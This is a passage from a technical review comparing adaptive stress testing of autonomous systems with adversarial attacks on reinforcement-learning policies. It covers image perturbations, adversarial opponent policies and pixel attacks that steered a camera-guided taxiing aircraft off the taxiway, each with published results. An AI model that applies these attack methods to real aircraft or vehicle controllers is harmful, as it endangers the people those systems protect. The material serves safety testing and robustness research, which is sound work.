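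Huang and colleagues attacked at every time step and calculated each change separately. Lin and colleagues attacked only when the policy strongly preferred one action to another, because the effect of an altered image depends on when it appears. In Pong, for example, an altered image can make the policy miss the ball when the ball is close to the paddle, but has no effect on the score when the ball is far away. In five Atari games, their method lowered the score as much as attacking at every step, with about a quarter as many altered images.

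Lin and colleagues also tried to lead a policy into a chosen state. They used the cross-entropy method to plan actions that would reach that state, then altered the policy's input images so that it would take those actions. This worked more than 70 per cent of the time. If the chosen state is a collision, the attack has the same goal as a stress test.

### The observation attacker as a decision process

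Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave such attacks a general form. The world is in state s, but the attacker shows the policy a false state ŝ from a permitted set B(s). The policy chooses an action for ŝ, and the world then changes according to that action and the true state s. Against the best attacker, the policy's expected total reward V satisfies

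V(s) = the minimum, over ŝ in B(s), of the expected value of r + γV(s′).

Here r is the policy's reward for the step, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next true state. Zhang and colleagues proved that repeatedly applying this equation converges to the right values. They also proved that if the policy is fixed and has no memory, the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process. The attacker's actions are the false states, and its reward is −r, with a large penalty for leaving B(s).

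AST has the same structure. If disturbances are drawn uniformly from B(s), their log-probability is constant inside the set and minus infinity outside it, so it excludes disturbances outside the set, as Zhang and colleagues' penalty does. If the policy's only reward is −1 for a crash, the attacker and the stress tester also have the same goal, which is to cause a crash. The result does not apply directly to a system with internal memory, such as ACAS X, unless the attacker's state includes that memory or the history that produced it.

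In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to attack a policy without needing access to the policy's internals. They tested it on simulated robots that earn reward for moving forwards, and compared it with random noise and several earlier attacks under the same limits.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Strongest earlier attack | Learned attacker |
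|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 |

The learned attacker made the four-legged Ant move backwards, whereas random noise reduced its reward by only 7 per cent. An engineer who tested only with random noise might have concluded that the controller tolerated sensor errors well. The last two columns show the lowest reward from many settings of each attack.

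Policies without neural networks can also have this weakness. Zhang and colleagues built a small grid world in which the policy is a table of the best action for every square. By showing the policy a neighbouring square instead of the true one, the attacker made the agent walk into a trap repeatedly. The policy was optimal assuming its observations were correct. A collision-avoidance system without a neural network could be vulnerable for the same reason, so this work is relevant to ACAS X as well as to learned driving software.

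### Adversarial policies

Gleave and colleagues attacked policies through the behaviour of an opponent in games between two simulated robots. Other researchers had trained the victim policies against earlier versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Because the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment, and the game becomes a single-player Markov decision process. Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker for 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent as long as the victims.

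In one game, a humanoid robot has to run past a blocker. A normal blocker stopped it in 47 per cent of games. The trained attacker stopped it in 86 per cent, although the attacker lay contorted on the ground and never stood up. The runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues prevented the runner from seeing where its opponent was. The runner then won 99 per cent of games against the attacker, but lost 78 per cent against the normal blocker. So the attacker had been winning because the runner could see it. Unfamiliar behaviour alone did not explain the result, since opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of games.

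The attacks did worse in a wrestling game between four-legged robots than in the same game between humanoids. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the attacker controlling fewer quantities in the victim's observations, 15 for the four-legged robots and 24 for the humanoids. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because a four-legged robot is also harder to make fall.

AST applied to the same game would probably find different failures. A model of how blockers normally behave would assign a very low probability to a blocker collapsing and staying down, so AST would search for a loss to a more ordinary opponent. The attacker was trained without such a model, so nothing in its training favored plausible behavior. The same is true of the adversarial driving policy that Chang and colleagues trained in 2026 to make other cars crash.

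### Tree search over image features

Attack researchers have also used Monte Carlo tree search. Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, present the search for a smallest-change attack as a game with two players. The game proceeds in turns:

1. A standard image-processing method finds distinctive features in the picture, such as corners and spots, without using the classifier.
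2. One player selects a feature, with the aim of reaching a misclassification through the smallest total change.
3. The other player selects pixels near that feature and makes them lighter or darker.
4. The game ends when the classifier gives the target label or the change exceeds the permitted distance.

In the software, the second player cooperates with the first. The final reward is one divided by the size of the change, so the tree search favours small changes, just as AST favours probable ones. Working with features instead of every pixel also leaves the search far fewer choices.

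Given one minute per image, the method was competitive with existing attacks on two standard sets of small images. It sometimes fooled larger networks in less than a second, including one that recognises traffic lights. Wicker and colleagues note that a real car's controller would also use other sensors, so misreading a traffic light in this test would not necessarily cause a driving failure.

The tree here represents a series of edits to one picture. Darkening two pixels usually gives the same result in either order, but a pilot who turns and then climbs may end up somewhere different from one who climbs first. The method is closest to the stress test of flight-planning software, which also built a single input piece by piece.

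Attack research can sometimes provide a guarantee that AST cannot. If an altered image fools a classifier, the nearest image that does so is at most that far from the original. For networks whose output can change only at a limited rate, *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) also gives a lower limit, a distance within which no change can fool the network. AST shows only that the most likely failure is at least as probable as the one it finds, which is equivalent to the first result.

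### Learning from weaker agents

Attacks and stress tests both work poorly when failures are so rare that the search has nothing to learn from. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) dealt with this by learning from earlier versions of the same agent, which fail more often. They tested one agent that drives a simulated racing car and another that keeps a humanoid robot standing.

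During training, the researchers recorded each run's starting conditions (the shape of the track or the robot's initial pose), how far the agent's training had progressed, and whether the agent failed. They then trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the training progress. To find a failure in the finished agent, the search draws 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses at random, tests the agent only on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeats until the agent fails.

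| Median over five agents | Runs per failure, random testing | Runs per failure, guided search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

Training the humanoid agent took fewer than 300,000 runs. Random testing with that many runs would still have had about a 6 per cent chance of finding no failure. Random testing took 77 hours of computing time on average to find a failure. The guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, so it was about 61 times as fast. For driving, it was 27 times as fast.

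Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to estimate the failure rate, through importance sampling. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95 per cent confidence, they needed 15,000 runs of the humanoid instead of 510,000, and 750 runs of the car instead of 11,000. These reductions of 34-fold and 14-fold are much smaller than those for finding one failure, because an estimate has to account for every kind of failure.

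A rough calculation with the humanoid figures shows why. The selected poses are about the riskiest one in 10,000 and lead to a failure about once in 33 runs, so they account for roughly one failure in every 330,000 random runs. Since the overall rate is one in 110,000, about two thirds of all failures start from poses the search would rarely select.

The method looks for the conditions most likely to break the agent, as an attack does, but draws all of them from the distribution that the agent will face, as a stress test does. It does not identify the most likely failure, and it controls only how a run starts. It also assumes that the finished agent fails in ways that resemble its earlier failures. Uesato and colleagues say the method would not be sufficient if the failures looked nothing alike. Attacks that transfer between networks depend on a similar assumption.

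### One problem or two?

The Interconnects blog post *Using RL's exploitation to debug* argues that failure search with reinforcement learning is "deeply coupled" to adversarial attacks. It proposes that robotics companies negate the reward they already use for a robot and train an agent to maximise the result in their simulators. Zhang and colleagues' attacker uses this same negated reward.

The strongest support for treating stress testing and adversarial attacks as one problem is that findings about attacks, including those about repairs, carry over to stress tests. Gleave and colleagues continued training the runner against the attacker that had beaten it, and the attacker's success rate fell from 87 to about 10 per cent. They then trained a new attacker against the repaired runner, and it won at least as often as the original had. The new attacker won by tripping the runner, so the repair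 seems to have removed the original weakness. Similarly, when Uesato and colleagues replayed the starting conditions that had caused failures during training, one humanoid agent now passed all of them but still failed from others. After fixing a failure, engineers should therefore run a new search instead of only replaying the old case.

The case for keeping stress testing and adversarial attacks separate is that the failures they find must be judged differently. An engineer may reasonably give low priority to a pattern of satellite-navigation errors that would occur by chance once in a billion journeys, but that low probability offers no protection if someone can transmit false navigation signals. A security test requires information about what an attacker can change and what resources that would take, which a model fitted to ordinary sensor noise does not contain.

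Collisions are also harder to interpret than wrong labels. Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games partly because in driving even the best possible policy may be exploitable. How often a trained attacker causes a crash is therefore a poor measure of how well the car drives. A search for a robot's failures might also find oddly shaped objects that it cannot pick up at all, which the robotics post calls "not that interesting". If the attacker's reward is just the negative of the system's reward, it does not distinguish these failures from useful ones.

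Work from 2025 and 2026 increasingly uses attack methods and differs mainly in how it treats probability. The JuliaCon example applies AST to an aircraft controller's observations, much as Huang and colleagues attacked the observations of agents playing Atari games. Chang and colleagues leave probability out, while Wu, Wei and colleagues use a realism penalty that partly accounts for it, which a plain attack does not.

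AST's high crash rate in the truck test was a clear success by the usual standard for attacks, though its crashes were far from the most likely ones. Testers can share algorithms with attack researchers, but they should not use success rate as their main measure, and they also need to report how probable the failures are.

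## Why the search becomes infeasible in high dimensions

In the tests of aircraft and pedestrians, the algorithm sets only a few numbers at each time step, such as six for an encounter between two aircraft. A single camera image contains thousands. If every pixel can have its own error, tree search and deep reinforcement learning both need many more simulator runs, often more than is practical. The size of the increase depends on which part of the problem has grown.

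### Four kinds of dimension

A problem's dimension is the number of separate quantities that describe it. In a stress test, the simulator's state, the disturbances at each step, the length of the run and the starting conditions each have their own dimension.

A large simulator state does not directly hinder the tree search that Lee and colleagues used, because the algorithm chooses seeds without access to the state. If ACAS X had ten times as many internal variables, each step might take longer to simulate, but the algorithm would still choose from the same seeds. Using seeds also means engineers don't have to collect the state of every module in a large simulator.

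Some other searches do depend on the state. A rapidly exploring random tree, a method from robotics, picks a target state at random, finds the closest state it has already reached, and tries disturbances that lead from there towards the target. Lee and colleagues point out that "closest" has no clear meaning when a state mixes many variables of different types and scales, such as an altitude, a heading and the last instruction to the pilot. This method also can't work directly with a simulator whose state is hidden.

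The number of values to search over is the number of disturbance values per time step multiplied by the number of steps. Six values per step over 50 steps make 300. The total also depends on the engineer's choice of time step, so simulating the same encounter at ten steps per second instead of one would raise it to 3,000.

Corso and colleagues warn that the space of disturbance sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run, and that long runs may require prohibitively large search trees. They expect reinforcement learning to handle long runs better because a policy does not store whole sequences. The same neural network picks the disturbances at every step, so it needs no more weights for 500 steps than for 50.

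Starting conditions are set only once per run, but a separate search for each one takes a lot of computation. Koren and Kochenderfer avoid this by training one shared network on many starting conditions at once.

### What the number of sequences shows

Suppose each of six disturbances can take three values at each step: a push one way, no push, or a push the other way. That gives 3⁶ = 729 combinations per step and 729⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁴³, sequences over 50 steps. A tester could simulate only a tiny fraction of them.

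The average number of random simulations needed to find a failure depends on the share of sequences that fail, not on the total number of sequences. If one sequence in 1,000 ends in a collision, finding one takes about 1,000 runs on average, whether there are a million possible sequences or 10¹⁴³.

A graded reward such as miss distance can make the search much easier still. If each of the 300 disturbances changed the miss distance by an amount that didn't depend on the others, the tester could simulate one run without disturbances, then try the other two levels of each disturbance with no others present. After 601 runs, the tester would know which of the 10¹⁴³ sequences brought the aircraft closest together. Real disturbances interact, so 601 runs would rarely be enough, but the example shows that a search can be easy even when the number of sequences is enormous.

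The number of possible combinations matters more when the reward doesn't reflect how close a run came to failure. If a software fault appears only when 20 particular on-off conditions coincide, and runs that meet 19 of them look normal, each random combination has about a one in a million chance of triggering the fault.

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) argues that AST needs exponentially more samples as the number of disturbances grows, because the set of possible actions grows exponentially. This is true if the search has to cover the whole set evenly. If miss distance guides the search, whether it is true depends on how much each run reveals about how to change the disturbances.

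### Random changes rarely work together

Tree search draws new disturbances at random. Each random seed sets all the disturbance values for a step at once, so using seeds does not reduce the number of disturbances that must combine to cause a failure. Progressive widening limits how many seeds the search tries, but does not affect which disturbances those seeds produce.

In a simple linear model, random perturbations fall further short of the worst case as the number of pixels grows. Suppose a controller's output is a weighted sum of N pixels, all with the same weight w, and the tester makes each pixel brighter or darker by δ. The most harmful pattern moves every pixel in the same direction and changes the output by Nwδ. With random signs, most of the changes cancel, and the output typically changes by only √N × wδ, about 1/√N of the worst case.

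Taking the best of many random patterns helps only a little. Unless N is very small, the best of 5,000 is typically about 3.7 times as strong as an ordinary one.

| Number of pixels | Best of 5,000 draws, as a share of the worst case | Draws needed to reach half of the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | about 20 |
| 128 | about 33% | about 150 million |
| 216,000 | about 0.8% | a number with over 12,000 digits |

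With 128 pixels, even five million draws would raise the share only from about a third to a little under a half. Changing one pixel at a time would find the worst pattern exactly in 129 runs, one with the original image and 128 with a single altered pixel each, because comparing them would show the direction of every weight. Both methods face the same 2¹²⁸ possible patterns, so the poor result comes from drawing whole patterns at random.

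Real networks are nonlinear and have unequal weights. If only ten of the 216,000 pixels affected the output, 5,000 random draws would almost certainly include one with all ten signs right. The number of disturbances that must act together therefore matters more than the number the tester can control. Using random signs in this model also favors random search, because every pixel changes by the full δ. If each pixel's change were instead drawn uniformly from −δ to δ, the best of 5,000 draws at 128 pixels would reach only about a fifth of the worst case.

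The same cancellation happens over time. Fifty equal sideways pushes in random directions typically change an aircraft's speed by about √50, or 7, times as much as one push, while 50 pushes in the same direction change it by 50 times as much. A collision that depends on one well-timed manoeuvre is therefore much easier to find by chance than one that needs pushes in the same direction throughout the run.

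High dimensions also weaken methods that predict a run's result from similar runs. Bayesian optimisation often does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar predictions for nearby inputs. Corso and colleagues note that Gaussian processes scale poorly to many dimensions and many samples. Two sequences of 300 random numbers between 0 and 1 are about 7.1 units apart on average, and about 95 per cent of pairs are between 6.6 and 7.6 units apart, so hardly any earlier run is close enough to a new one to predict its result well.

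### Harmless noise is hard to remove

AST has to find a failure that is also probable, so every disturbance that does not contribute to the failure should stay near its average. At the crossing, random draws could rarely keep even four sensor errors close to zero at once, and each further disturbance makes this less likely. The chance that ten errors all fall within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero is about one in 100 billion.

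The gap in log-probability between a random run and the undisturbed run grows with the number of random inputs. With 300 independent Gaussian numbers, a random run is about 150 units below the undisturbed run on average. The most probable of 2,000 random runs would still be about 110 units below, even if the tester did not require it to end in a failure. With 600 numbers, the average gap is 300 units, and the smallest in 2,000 runs is about 245.

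A tree search can improve on these figures somewhat by reusing good seeds near the start of the run.

### Learning from noisy rewards

Deep reinforcement learning can learn a useful direction gradually, without having to find it by chance in a single draw, but it has difficulty working out which disturbances helped. If one disturbance helped but the other 299 cancelled its effect, the algorithm may push the helpful one in the wrong direction.

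In the linear model with N Gaussian disturbances of equal weight, the policy-gradient estimate from a single run has a standard deviation √(N+1) times as large as the slope being estimated. Averaging over M runs divides this standard deviation by √M, so it takes about N runs to reduce it to the size of the slope.

Finding a rough direction for one adjustment takes about 300 runs for 300 disturbances and about 216,000 runs for a single image with 216,000 values. At three minutes per run, the image would take 450 days for one adjustment, and the algorithm would need many.

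The number of runs needed to estimate a rough gradient grows in proportion to N, whereas the number of random draws needed to reach half of the worst case grows exponentially. An attacker with access to a network's internals needs less computation than either method, because one backward pass gives the gradient for every input pixel. Attacks on large images can therefore be practical even when a black-box stress test with as many disturbances as the image has pixels is not.

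Longer runs add noise, just as extra disturbances do, because the total reward depends on every step. The algorithm can remove some of this noise by ignoring rewards that came before the disturbance it is evaluating, since a push at second 40 cannot affect anything at second 10. It still has to separate that disturbance's effects from those of everything that happened afterwards.

### Steering an aircraft off the taxiway

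Julian and colleagues tested AST on a neural network that steers an aircraft using camera images. In the flight simulator X-Plane 11, a Cessna 208B taxis at 5 metres per second while a camera on its right wing takes one picture per second. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle at which it is pointing. The rudder command is 0.015 times the distance in metres plus 0.008 times the angle in degrees.

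The camera produces colour images of 200 by 360 pixels, or 216,000 values. Before passing each image to the network, Julian and colleagues removed the sky and the aircraft's nose, converted the picture to 128 by 256 greyscale pixels, divided it into 128 blocks and averaged the 16 brightest pixels in each block. This left an image of 8 by 16 pixels. They then shifted every image to an average brightness of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, to make the network less sensitive to changes in lighting.

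The controller did well in 400 ordinary simulations under four types of cloud cover. The aircraft started up to 5 metres from the centreline, with its heading off by up to 20 degrees. After 20 seconds it was never more than 1.015 metres from the centreline or more than 2 degrees off the right heading.

In the stress test, a run counted as a failure if the aircraft moved more than 10 metres from the centreline before travelling 200 metres along the taxiway. Travelling 200 metres takes about 40 seconds at this speed, so each run contained roughly 40 images, with over 5,000 pixels in total that the algorithm could alter.

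To choose the pixel changes, Julian and colleagues replaced tree search with Marabou, a program that proves properties of neural networks. The tester gives Marabou an image, a limit δ on the change to any pixel, and a target change ε in the rudder command. Marabou either finds a permitted alteration that achieves the target or proves that none exists. To find the largest achievable change in the command, they ran ten queries in parallel with different values of ε, narrowed the range to the gap between the largest value that succeeded and the smallest that failed, and repeated this until the gap was at most 0.003.

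The tree search then chose only δ, once per second. Marabou solved for the largest possible increase in the rudder command if δ was positive, and the largest decrease if it was negative. The probability model was a normal distribution for δ, so an image with smaller changes counted as more likely.

This reduction from 128 numbers to one loses very little here. The network has no memory, so an altered image affects the aircraft only through a single rudder command. Many alterations produce the same command, and under this probability model the best has the smallest δ, which is the kind Marabou finds. The main loss is that the search can use only a few fixed values of δ. A controller with memory or several outputs would be harder to reduce this way, because an image could then affect more than one command.

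This method treats the simulator and the aircraft as black boxes, but Marabou needs the controller network's structure and weights. It also has to analyse the network thoroughly, so Julian and colleagues kept the network very small, with 32 hidden units.

### The smallest disturbance that caused a failure

In the simplest version of the test, the search could set δ only to its full positive or full negative value.

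| Size of δ | Failure found | Images before failure | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | No | none | none |
| 0.027 | No | none | none |
| 0.028 | Yes | 26 | −125.8 |
| 0.029 | Yes | 24 | −123.0 |
| 0.035 | Yes | 21 | −147.9 |
| 0.040 | Yes | 11 | −98.1 |

A change of 0.028 is about 7 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Finding no failure at 0.027 does not prove that the aircraft is safe at that level, because two choices at each of 40 steps give about 10¹² sequences, and the search simulated only a small fraction of them from one starting position.

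At 0.040, a constant push in one direction was enough to take the aircraft off the left side of the taxiway. At 0.035, a constant push was not enough, but the search found that turning the aircraft right first made it swing back sharply and leave the taxiway on the left. Julian and colleagues call this failure non-obvious, and an engineer who tried only constant pushes would have missed it.

To see how much Marabou contributed, the researchers replaced it with random search. At each step, they generated 5,000 random alterations with δ at 0.035 and used the one that changed the rudder command most. This took about as long as Marabou, but the aircraft never moved more than 5 metres from the centreline.

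The linear model predicts this kind of result. It gives the best of 5,000 random patterns about a third of the worst-case effect, equivalent to running Marabou with δ at about 0.012, and Marabou's own patterns did not cause a failure until δ reached 0.028. The real network is not linear, so the agreement is only rough, but the random baseline clearly failed because its pixel changes were not coordinated. The tree search above it failed for the same reason.

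The failures also pointed to a weakness that an engineer could investigate. The altered images darkened the lines at the edges of the taxiway and changed the rudder command most when the aircraft was crossing a gap between the dashes of the centreline. To check whether the gaps mattered, Julian and colleagues ran the same attack policy from other points along the taxiway. The aircraft reached the edge when it crossed the centreline between dashes, and otherwise stayed on the taxiway.

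The log-likelihoods in the table depend only on the largest change to any pixel and ignore how unlikely the pattern is, so they are not realistic estimates of how often such failures occur. In the linear model, 128 independent pixel errors would all have the right sign about once in 3 × 10³⁸ images, and the attack needs suitable patterns in many images in a row.

### More choices, worse paths

With the maximum δ at 0.035, the search found a less probable failure when it had more values of δ to choose from. The extra values should have let it find a more probable one, since it could use weak disturbances wherever strong ones were unnecessary.

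| Values of δ available | Images before failure | Average size of δ | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 0.035 | −147.9 |
| 3 | 35 | 0.030 | −215.9 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.031 | −213.9 |
| 6 | 46 | 0.028 | −249.5 |

The larger sets all include the original two values, −0.035 and 0.035, so the path that scored −147.9 was still available and the best possible score cannot have fallen. The search failed to find that path or one that scored as well. Under the probability model, the paths it returned were at least 10²⁸ times less likely than the path that scored −147.9.

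The path with three values scored 68 units worse than the path with two. The published scores are consistent with a standard deviation of 0.01 for δ, with a fixed penalty of about 0.92 for each image and a further 6.1 for each full-strength disturbance. On those figures, the path with three values contains 30 full-strength disturbances and five undisturbed images, while the path with two values needed only 21 full-strength disturbances. The nine extra disturbances account for 55 of the 68 units, and the path's greater length accounts for the other 13.

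Julian and colleagues explain that tree search spends time on weak disturbances, which are less likely to cause failures. The rollouts probably make this worse. If they choose uniformly among the available values, the average strength of a random disturbance falls from 0.035 with two values to 0.021 with six, so fewer rollouts come close enough to failure to guide the search. Julian and colleagues also sped up the search by estimating new rollouts from a stored set, which may have added errors. They report only one result for each setting, so the order of the three larger sets of disturbance values could be partly due to chance.

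Julian and colleagues also tried a deep Q-network, a deep reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each available action. It scored −197.2 with two values of δ, −252.9 with four and −166.7 with six. They conclude that it scales better than tree search as the number of actions grows.

That conclusion rests mainly on the result with six values, because tree search scored better with both two and four. The comparison is also uneven because tree search always began near the centreline, while the Q-network's runs began up to 5 metres away and at various angles, which may have made some failures easier to find. Training the Q-network took 24 to 36 hours, compared with 1 to 6 hours for a tree search, but the trained network can be used from any starting position.

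### Is adaptive stress testing scalable?

Lee and colleagues describe AST as suitable for "black-box testing of large systems", while Julian and colleagues write that earlier work "has only considered low-dimensional problems". These statements can both be true because Julian and colleagues are referring to the number of values the search has to choose, not the size of the system being tested. Lee and colleagues tested a large, internally complicated system, but their search controlled only six numbers per second.

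The claim about large systems is well supported in a narrow sense. In Lee and colleagues' tree search, the number of simulator calls grows in proportion to the number of runs and their length, and does not depend on how many variables the system has. But this result does not cover the number of runs required, which increases with extra disturbances.

The taxiing experiment does not show that AST can search directly among thousands of disturbances either. Marabou reduced the search to about 40 numbers per run, compared with roughly 300 in an aircraft encounter. Julian and colleagues say their method scales well to networks with "hundreds of input variables", which fits the 128 pixels they used but is far below the original 216,000.

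Recent papers still disagree about whether the search scales, but they don't measure it. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) still describes AST as scalable, citing the aircraft tests. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) say in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* that adaptive search methods are largely limited to simple scenarios and are inefficient in high-dimensional spaces, and they give the 2018 crossing experiment as one example.

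Yang and colleagues train a neural network to predict which starting situations will lead to a failure, rather than testing that experiment's method. They use the network to select tests and update it with the results. They describe each situation with 60 numbers in two of their three test environments and with 10 in the third, where a two-legged robot walks over rough ground. They evaluate the network with average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the network ranks failures above safe cases.

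After 150,000 tests, the score rose from 0.119 to 0.592 in one environment with 60 numbers and from 0.081 to 0.156 in the other. For the walking robot, it rose from 0.182 to 0.267. The largest gain and the lowest final score both came from environments with 60 numbers, so dimension alone does not explain the results. Searching these environments is also easier than searching over 60 independent numbers, because the numbers are the positions of six objects in five successive frames, and one frame largely determines the next. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may scale less well in extremely high-dimensional spaces.

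Having few disturbances per step does not guarantee a good result either. In the 2026 truck test, AST controlled only the error in one vehicle's estimated position, but the collisions it found were far less probable than ordinary random runs.

An engineer could measure the effect of the number of disturbances directly by changing only that number and keeping the scenario and the failure the same. For example, they could add sensor errors that have no effect on the vehicle and record how many more runs the search needs to find a failure of the same probability. Repeating this with errors that must act together would show how many of the extra runs come from ruling out harmless errors and how many from finding the right combination.

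## Ways to make a large search tractable

A tester can shrink a large search by controlling fewer variables, splitting a scene into smaller ones, using less computation for each run, or concentrating on the moments that decide the outcome. Each method excludes some failures from the search or requires information that a black-box test does not provide.

The simplest approach is to make several disturbances share one value. In one crossing test in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, the car detects objects with a 30-beam laser scanner. The tester adds the same error to every beam that hits an object, so it sets one number instead of up to 30. This means it cannot find a crash that requires some beams to overestimate distance and others to underestimate it.

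### Searching among images that a generator can draw

Adding the same error to every pixel of a camera image would only make the whole picture brighter or darker, so testers need another way to shrink the search. They use a generative model, a neural network that learns from examples to produce new images from a short list of numbers called a latent vector. The tester then searches over the latent vector instead of the pixels.

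Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained such a generator on 10,000 frames from an agent playing an Atari game. Each frame the agent sees has 84 by 84 pixels, or 7,056 values, while the latent vector has 100 values. Generators of this type tend to blur small objects, which would erase the ball in Pong. Rupprecht and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the pixels that influence the agent's choices, and penalised the generator when the agent reacted differently to a redrawn frame than to the original.

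The search then adjusts the latent vector until the agent produces a chosen response, such as predicting a very low reward. It uses gradients computed through both the agent and the generator, so it needs access to the agent's internals.

Rupprecht and colleagues applied this to a simulated driving agent that had trained among careful pedestrians, who crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. They generated scenes in which the agent expected a low reward. These showed traffic lights and other cars, but never a car about to hit a person. They suspected that the agent had not learned that pedestrians matter. When they moved it to an environment where pedestrians crossed while looking at their phones, the agent ran them over.

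The generator had also learned from scenes with careful pedestrians, so the pedestrians may have been missing because it could not draw a person in front of a moving car, whatever the agent expected. A gap in the generated images is a good reason to run a test, but does not replace the test. Here the evidence came from the drive among distracted pedestrians.

One way to check a generator is to let the agent play from frames the generator has redrawn. In Pong, the agent scored 14 with both the original frames and those from the improved generator, but −8 with frames from a standard generator. In Q*bert, its score fell from 64 to 31 even with the improved generator, which must have left out something the agent relies on. A search with that generator could miss failures that depend on the same detail. Such a search also produces isolated moments, without showing how the agent could reach them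 or how probable they are.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) used a generator for the taxiing aircraft to prove safety rather than search for failures. The generator takes four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading angle, and two latent values for other variation, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. Connecting the generator to the controller forms a single network with 4 inputs instead of 128.

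Katz and colleagues divided the distance and the angle into 128 ranges each, giving 16,384 cells. For each cell, they calculated the lowest and highest steering commands the controller could give for any image the generator could produce, then used these to find the cells the aircraft could reach next. A grid over the image's 128 pixels would have 2¹²⁸ cells, even with only two ranges per pixel.

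Katz and colleagues proved that an aircraft starting within 10 metres of the centreline and 10 degrees of the right heading reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it is compatible with the earlier stress test, in which small pixel changes steered the taxiing aircraft off the runway. They leave pixel noise, other weather and other times of day to future work.

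One study checked an image generator's coverage by measuring how far each real training image was from the nearest image the generator could produce. One of the two candidate generators did badly because it produced only images of the gaps between the centreline dashes, so a proof based on it would have covered almost none of the views that contain a dash. This check can't detect conditions that are also missing from the training images.

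### Splitting traffic into pairs

The number of possible disturbances also grows with the number of vehicles. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) tests a car turning left onto a two-lane road with four other cars nearby. At each step, each of the other cars can behave normally, brake or accelerate by one of two amounts, toggle its indicator, or change whether it will turn. That makes seven options per car and 7⁴ = 2,401 combinations for all four.

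Their aim was to draw many different failures, each as often as its probability warrants, rather than to find the single most likely one. Let v(s) be the probability that a run now in state s ends in a collision. If disturbance x leads from s to s′, the tester chooses it with probability

π(x | s) = p(x | s) × v(s′) / v(s).

Suppose the other driver behaves normally 99 per cent of the time, which leads to a state with a collision probability of 0.001, and accelerates 1 per cent of the time, which leads to a state with a collision probability of 0.5. Then v(s) is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.006, and the tester makes the driver accelerate in 83 per cent of runs.

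Over a whole run, each v(s′) cancels the v(s) of the next step. Only the first and last values of v remain, and the last is 1 for a collision and 0 for a safe ending. The tester therefore never draws a safe run, and it draws each failing run with its true probability divided by the total probability of failure. This is the ideal distribution for importance sampling.

Corso and colleagues calculate v with dynamic programming, which works backwards. It sets v to 1 in every collision state and 0 in every safe final state, then gives each earlier state the probability-weighted average of its possible successors' values. Rare failures don't slow the calculation because it starts from the collisions.

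A large search is difficult because each added car multiplies the number of states. With position and speed each rounded to 15 values, a car has 900 possible states, so two cars have 810,000 and five have about 6 × 10¹⁴. Corso and colleagues therefore solved four separate problems, each with the tested car and one other. A neural network then combined the four estimates, with weights that depend on the situation, and added its own estimate of what the pairs leave out. They also allowed only one car to be disturbed at each step, which reduced the possible combinations of disturbances from 2,401 to 28.

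| Method | Runs ending in a collision | Average log-probability of the disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 0.11% | −0.44 |
| All disturbances equally likely | 3.3% | −7.37 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.27% | −0.44 |
| Pairs combined by a network | 22.2% | −0.95 |

The combined pairs produced about 200 times as many collisions as random simulation and 7 times as many as drawing all disturbances with equal probability. The log-probabilities appear to be averages per time step, because a single hard acceleration has a log-probability of −6.9.

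With exact estimates of v, every run from a start that can lead to a collision would have ended in one, and the collisions would have been as probable as those from random simulation. The 22 per cent and the gap between −0.95 and −0.44 therefore measure the accuracy lost by approximating v. Over about 20 steps, the gap adds up to roughly 10 units, so a typical collision from this method is thousands of times less probable than one from random simulation.

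Solving each pair of cars separately works best when one other car causes the crash. If one car blocks the tested car's way out while another approaches, neither pair shows the danger on its own, and the combining network has to learn it from runs of the full scene. The one-car limit rules out crashes that require two drivers to act at the same moment. The tester must also be able to read and set the simulator's state, which was impossible with the compiled ACAS X prototype.

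### Sharing one policy among many aircraft

In *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*, Guo, Brittain and Wei tested software that keeps aircraft apart by telling them to speed up or slow down. In each run, 30 aircraft fly along two crossing routes. The tester controls up to five of them, and the software controls the others.

If five aircraft can each slow down, hold speed or speed up, there are 243 combinations of actions per step. Guo and colleagues avoid choosing among these by training one network on the experience of all five aircraft. Each aircraft runs its own copy, which receives information only about that aircraft and its five nearest neighbours and selects one of the three actions. Adding another aircraft does not make the network larger.

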